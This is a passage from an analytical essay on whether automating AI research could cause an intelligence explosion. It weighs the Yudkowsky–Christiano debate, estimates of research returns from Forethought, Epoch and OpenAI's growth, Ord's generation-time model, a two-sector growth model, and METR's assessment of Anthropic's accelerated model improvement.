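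Christiano had a similar objection to Yudkowsky's claim that people who accepted gradualist arguments kept being "caught flatfooted" by new AI systems. He replied that only someone who had made their own predictions could say this. He was willing to accept that they disagreed about nothing observable before the end, but said that in that case Yudkowsky should not "claim credit for the worldview making great predictions". When Christiano proposed a bet that the world economy would grow 10 percent in a single year before any catastrophe, he noted that he could win at any time, but Yudkowsky could win only when the world ended.

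Because Yudkowsky's view has few testable consequences, ordinary growth can't confirm it, and his confidence has to come from somewhere else. That doesn't make the view false, and he gave reasons for expecting output to be uninformative. He and Christiano later disagreed about something unrelated to output, the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put it at 16 percent or more, and Christiano at first put it below 4 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025, a result at least four times as probable on Yudkowsky's forecast as on Christiano's initial one. Christiano had said, however, that such a medal could come well before any large economic effect, so the result is evidence about how quickly AI abilities can jump, not about the path of output.

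### Productivity figures and AI's share in them

The official figures so far look like those of an ordinary decade. Since late 2019, American output per hour has grown only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than its long-run average. One strong quarter would hardly change that, since growth at an annual rate of 5 percent adds only 1.2 percent over three months. Single quarters can also be misleading. Output per hour jumped in 2020 partly because lockdowns put many low-paid workers out of work, which raised the average among those still employed.

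The figures don't show how much of this growth came from AI. AI's contribution could be larger than the extra 0.1 points if other sources of growth have weakened, or close to zero if they have strengthened. The economists whose views Conversable Economist reported in 2026 expected AI's effect on growth to stay modest for at least a decade or two. Jones's comparison of transistors with productivity gives one reason to expect this, since enormous progress in one input can raise output only a little while other inputs limit it.

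Spending on AI also raises output before AI makes anyone more productive, because a new data centre counts as output in the year it is built. Yudkowsky accepted in 2021 that heavy investment could add hundreds of billions of dollars a year to world output. But 500 billion dollars is less than half a percent of world output, so investment on that scale would still leave growth far below the 8 percent in the example.

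An extra percentage point of productivity growth from AI would take about nine years to detect if yearly growth typically varies by 1.5 points around its average. The average over nine years would then be uncertain by about half a point, so the extra point would be twice the uncertainty. An increase to 10 percent growth would stand out within a year.

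## What data from AI research can test

Better AI should speed up AI companies' own research well before it noticeably changes national output. AI systems already write code, run experiments and generate training data for their successors, so the feedback loop that Yudkowsky found missing from the past century now operates in at least one industry. The third premise of the objection fails in that industry, because AI research should progress at different rates depending on whether the loop is strong or weak.

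Christiano thought that progress in AI was informative even while humans did almost all the work. In his view, k is above 1 well before takeoff and AI moves through the range of human ability slowly but at a rising rate, so one can forecast the speed of takeoff from the rate of progress under human researchers. He was answering a post on recursive self-improvement, which claimed that sufficiently smart AI will quickly leave humans far behind, and he took its supporters to believe that what matters is the moment when an AI crosses k = 1. He saw no reason why AI should be far better at improving AI than at other skilled work, since programs that write code seemed likely to reach human level at about the same time as AI in other fields.

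If he is right, the pace of human research can be used to set the timescale, which data on brains and chess programs could not do. Forethought estimates that better software alone halves the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance about every six months. If AI systems took over the research and worked at the same pace as the humans they replaced, the next doubling of efficiency would also take about six months. With r at 1.5, each doubling would then take 79 percent as long as the one before, and efficiency would become infinite after 29 months. With r at 1.2, efficiency would become infinite after 55 months.

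The weak point in this estimate is how quickly AI takes over from human researchers. The computing power that trains a leading model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Forethought expects that number to reach many millions within a few years. Its rough guess is that efficiency might then double every month or two from the start. If the first doubling takes one month, the 29 months fall to five. So the pace of human research determines the timing only if AI researchers arrive gradually, as Christiano expected.

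### Estimating r for AI software

Researchers estimate r for software as economists do for chips or corn, by comparing the growth of efficiency with the growth of research input. In image recognition, efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The research group Epoch AI measured input by the number of researchers in the field and arrived at an r of 1.4, which means that cumulative research doubled about every 13 months. Forethought collected this estimate and several others:

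| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The range for image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4, so even in the field that Forethought considers most relevant, the true value could be above or below 1. The estimate in the last row is even rougher. It is a typical efficiency gain of 28 percent a year divided by the 7 percent annual growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Later estimates based on counts of published papers have central values above 1 for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, but their ranges are also very wide.

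Forethought then adjusts these figures by judgement. Most of them cover only training efficiency. Techniques applied after training might raise r by up to a factor of two, and new abilities that efficiency figures miss might double it again, so Forethought's best guess for r is 1 to 4. But the historical gains came while computing power was growing fast, and with hardware held constant the guess falls to between 0.5 and 2. These adjustments are about as large as the distance between the estimates and the threshold, so whether the model predicts an explosion depends largely on them.

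The underlying series are also short. For most fields, the data give only an average rate of improvement over about a decade, so the estimates are based on the assumption that progress was steady. Research input is hard to count as well. For example, language models rely on "residual connections", a way of passing signals past some layers of a network, which came from work on image recognition. Counting only papers about language leaves out that work, but counting all AI papers includes many that never helped language models.

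### Inputs that rose together

OpenAI's growth allows a more direct estimate. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the company's spending on computing power rose about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the software efficiency of language models rose about threefold. We can combine computing power and staff into a single measure of research input by weighting each by its contribution. The weight on computing power, w, is the percentage by which research input rises when computing power for experiments rises by one percent and staff stays the same. The weight on staff is 1 − w.

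If the number of AI researchers grows while computing power stays fixed, only the researchers' part of the input grows, so whether there is an explosion depends on returns of (1 − w) × r.

| w | r from OpenAI's growth | Returns with computing power fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| One third | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Two thirds | 0.96 | 0.32 |

All three rows fit the same few years of data. The estimate of r hardly changes between them, but the forecast ranges from an explosion to a rapid fizzle. An explosion requires w to be below about 0.16. Yudkowsky's objection applies here in a milder form, because staff and computing power grew together and we can't tell from the data what would happen if only one of them grew.

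One guess at w comes from OpenAI's budget. In 2024 the company spent about 700 million dollars on salaries and a billion on computing power for research, so computing was 59 percent of the total, or up to 75 percent counting only research staff and including their shares in the company. In a competitive market, a company would divide its spending in proportion to what each input contributes at the margin, which puts w at about two thirds. Assuming this division is a strong assumption for a company whose staff doubles every year. The estimate of r also leaves out everyone who works elsewhere. If the input of the whole research community only doubled each year, r would be 1.6 before any correction for computing power.

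Forethought gives some reasons why fixed hardware might matter less than the table implies. Better software can reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. If every efficiency gain reduced that need in proportion, the whole r would apply again. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. On the other hand, larger computers may have made it possible to try new algorithms, and fixed hardware would end that supply of easy discoveries. How much fixed hardware matters depends on whether the important experiments have to be close to the size of the largest models. If they do, running more small experiments would not replace them.

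### Proposed experiments

One proposed experiment would vary computing power without changing the staff. It would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they improve an algorithm. If work doesn't overlap, four times the computing power should make progress about 1.6 times as fast when w is one third and 2.5 times as fast when it is two thirds. This would carry out the kind of test that Yudkowsky imagined for Intel's engineers. Randomly varying access to AI assistants would measure how much they add to research input.

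A second proposal is to take algorithms that researchers found with small training runs and see how well they work in large ones. If the gains carry over, computing power is less of a bottleneck. A third is to separate the effects of better algorithms and better data by training old algorithms on new data and new algorithms on old data. If most of the past gains came from data, AI researchers might find it harder to continue them by thinking alone, although AI can also filter data and generate more.

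None of these experiments would be decisive. A test at the scale of the largest models costs as much as training one, which only a few companies can afford. The experiments would also cover a narrow range of budgets. Results from four times the usual computing power are weak evidence about a laboratory with a million times the usual number of researchers. Still, a rough value of w would rule out some rows of the table above, whereas another few years of OpenAI's growth figures would not.

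### Ord's generation time

In two papers from 2026, economists and philosophers have worked out more carefully what an explosion requires. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the equation that most recent models share,

dA/dt = cA^q,

where A is the capability of AI and c is a constant. Growth is exponential if q is 1 and hyperbolic if q is greater. The equation follows from the idea equation, dA/dt = d L^a A^f, if A is the efficiency of AI software and all the researchers are AI systems. Their number is then L = C × A, where C is the available computing power. With C fixed, q equals a + f. (Ord calls this exponent r, but it is a different quantity from the returns to research, although both pass 1 at the same point.)

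Ord points out that such a model accounts for increases in the amount of AI labour but not in the AI's intelligence. He regards it as a lower bound, since a company could also work on making its systems more intelligent.

He then replaces the power of A with any function F(A). A small gain dA takes dA/F(A) of time, so the time needed to reach infinity is the sum of all these steps,

t* = ∫ dA / F(A), from the starting level to infinity.

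If this sum is finite, as it is when F(A) = A², A becomes infinite at a finite date. When F(A) = A log A, the growth rate keeps rising but the sum is infinite, so A stays finite at every date. Monthly growth of 10, then 20, then 30 percent is compatible with either kind of path, so a rising growth rate is not enough to show that growth is hyperbolic.

A more practical difficulty is that each cycle of the loop takes time, because a new model has to finish training before it can help design the next one. Ord calls this delay the generation time and proves that A becomes infinite at a finite date only if two conditions hold. The generation times must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, and the gains must add up without limit. If the generation time always stays above some minimum greater than zero, A cannot become infinite at a finite date, however much each generation improves on the last.

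Whether a model reaches infinity at a finite date is a poor guide to what matters in practice, though, as two of Ord's examples show. In the first, the nth generation takes, say, 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, it takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second reaches infinity at a finite date. But if A starts at 2, the first example brings it to a 620-digit number in three generations, which take 22 months. The second needs almost ten years to add 10 to A and about a century to make it infinite. Ord also warns that making research ten times as fast could be dangerous even without an explosion.

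The generation time does matter for forecasts. In the earlier example with r at 1.5 and a first doubling of six months, the tenth doubling takes about three weeks. If training a new model always takes at least three months, keeping up that pace would require each generation to be several times as efficient as the last, or much of the progress to come from changes that need no new training run. Forethought thinks training could get shorter, because a company can use part of each efficiency gain to finish sooner. A thirtyfold gain could cut a run to a third of its length and leave a factor of ten for a larger model. Ord expects training time to reach some minimum, after which growth would settle into a very fast exponential and eventually level off.

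Ord fits no data, and his result implies that measurements over any finite period can't settle whether A goes to infinity, because that depends on F over its whole range. An r above 1 today is evidence for an explosion, though r could fall later. But most people are worried about a finite rise. In the same example, efficiency rises a thousandfold in the first 26 of the 29 months. Forecasting that rise requires r to hold for ten doublings, and software for language models has already gone through more than ten since 2012.

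### More than one kind of research

Software researchers also depend on progress in chips, and chip designers depend on software. In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model growth with a network of research sectors, where advances in one sector make research in the others more productive. In the model, automation strengthens these links and adds an economic loop, since higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

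A simpler example with two sectors shows why the links matter. Let r be 0.8 for software and 5 for chips, and suppose that the number of AI researchers is proportional to the efficiency of software times the performance of chips. AI does all the software research and a share m of the chip research, and human input stays constant. In steady growth, software efficiency grows at 0.8 times the growth rate of AI researchers and chip performance at 5m times that rate. The number of AI researchers grows at the sum of the two, so growth accelerates if

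0.8 + 5m > 1.

With software alone, progress would slow down, but automating just over 4 percent of chip research is enough to cause an explosion in the whole system. The share has to be above 14 percent if the true r for chips is 1.4, as it would be if faster computers had done much of the chip designers' work.

In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. They set the model's parameters to match past trends in AI progress, but they assume the two automation levels, and the past trends contain no example of either. They also find that bottlenecks don't change the result as long as automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough, which also depends on future progress.

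Ord's generation time casts more doubt on the date than on the condition. A better chip design doesn't help until a factory has produced it in quantity. If that takes two years, the loop through chips can run three times in six years. The software loop is much faster, but in this example software can't explode without the chips.

### Anthropic's doubled pace

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reported the most direct measurement of the loop so far in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

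Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main evidence for METR's estimate is an index combining many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

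Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train the models themselves) did not cause the speed-up. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Readers can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

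If the guess is right, AI must be multiplying research labour by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubled pace. Capability grows through better software and more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Software progress depends on research labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, research labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, to between four and nine times its old level. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the required increase may be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

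The calculation leaves out growth in the computing power used for experiments, which is separate from training compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for experiments when its researchers become more productive. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. A threefold speed-up then requires about seven times the labour if computing power stays on its old path, but only three times if computing power rises in the same proportion. After accounting for the growth in computing power, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. OpenAI's growth figures raise the same difficulty, and it remains even in these data, which are the best available.

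### From a speed-up to r

A doubling in the pace of progress doesn't show that r is above 1. Suppose that human research input doubles every year, and that AI suddenly makes researchers twice as productive but then improves no further. The pace of progress doubles at first, but falls to 1.5 times its old level within seven months because the researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. To keep the pace doubled, the boost from AI would have to double every year. These figures are the same for every r, since r determines both the old pace and how quickly faster progress uses up the easy ideas. The size of the speed-up is therefore evidence of how much AI adds to research input, but it is little evidence of how much progress that input will produce.

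What happens next does depend on the loop's strength, m × r, which is a version of Yudkowsky's k. As in the growth models, m is the percentage by which research input rises when AI gets one percent better. While k is below 1, the pace settles at 1/(1 − k) times its old level, the same formula that gave the number of neutrons in the uranium pile. If the pace has settled at double its old level, k is 0.5. If it has settled at 1.4 times, the figure for all developers, k is 0.29, and if it has settled at 2.9 times, the highest of METR's figures, k is 0.66.

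But Anthropic's pace may still be rising. The next table assumes that the loop starts at full strength and that human input again doubles every year.

| k | Time until the pace has doubled | Pace a year after that, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Never quite gets there | Just under 2 times |
| 0.75 | 19 months | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 12 months | 4 times |
| 1.5 | 7 months | Infinite |

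A single estimate of "about twice as fast" fits every row. Another year of measurements would distinguish between the rows, provided the index remains reliable and METR or someone else still has access to the data. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, which roughly matches the last row. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR found no sign of a bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. This finding counts somewhat against the first row, but it is weaker evidence about r, because diminishing returns are hard to see while both AI labour and computing power are growing quickly.

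Getting from k to r also requires m, which depends on both the work AI can do and the work it can't yet do. If AI did half of all research work instantly, people would still have to do the other half, so research could go at most twice as fast.

Suppose the pace had settled at double, so that k is 0.5. If m were 0.25, r would be 2, and k would pass 1 once m rose above 0.5. If m were 0.63, r would be 0.8, and k would stay below 1 even at full automation, when m is 1.
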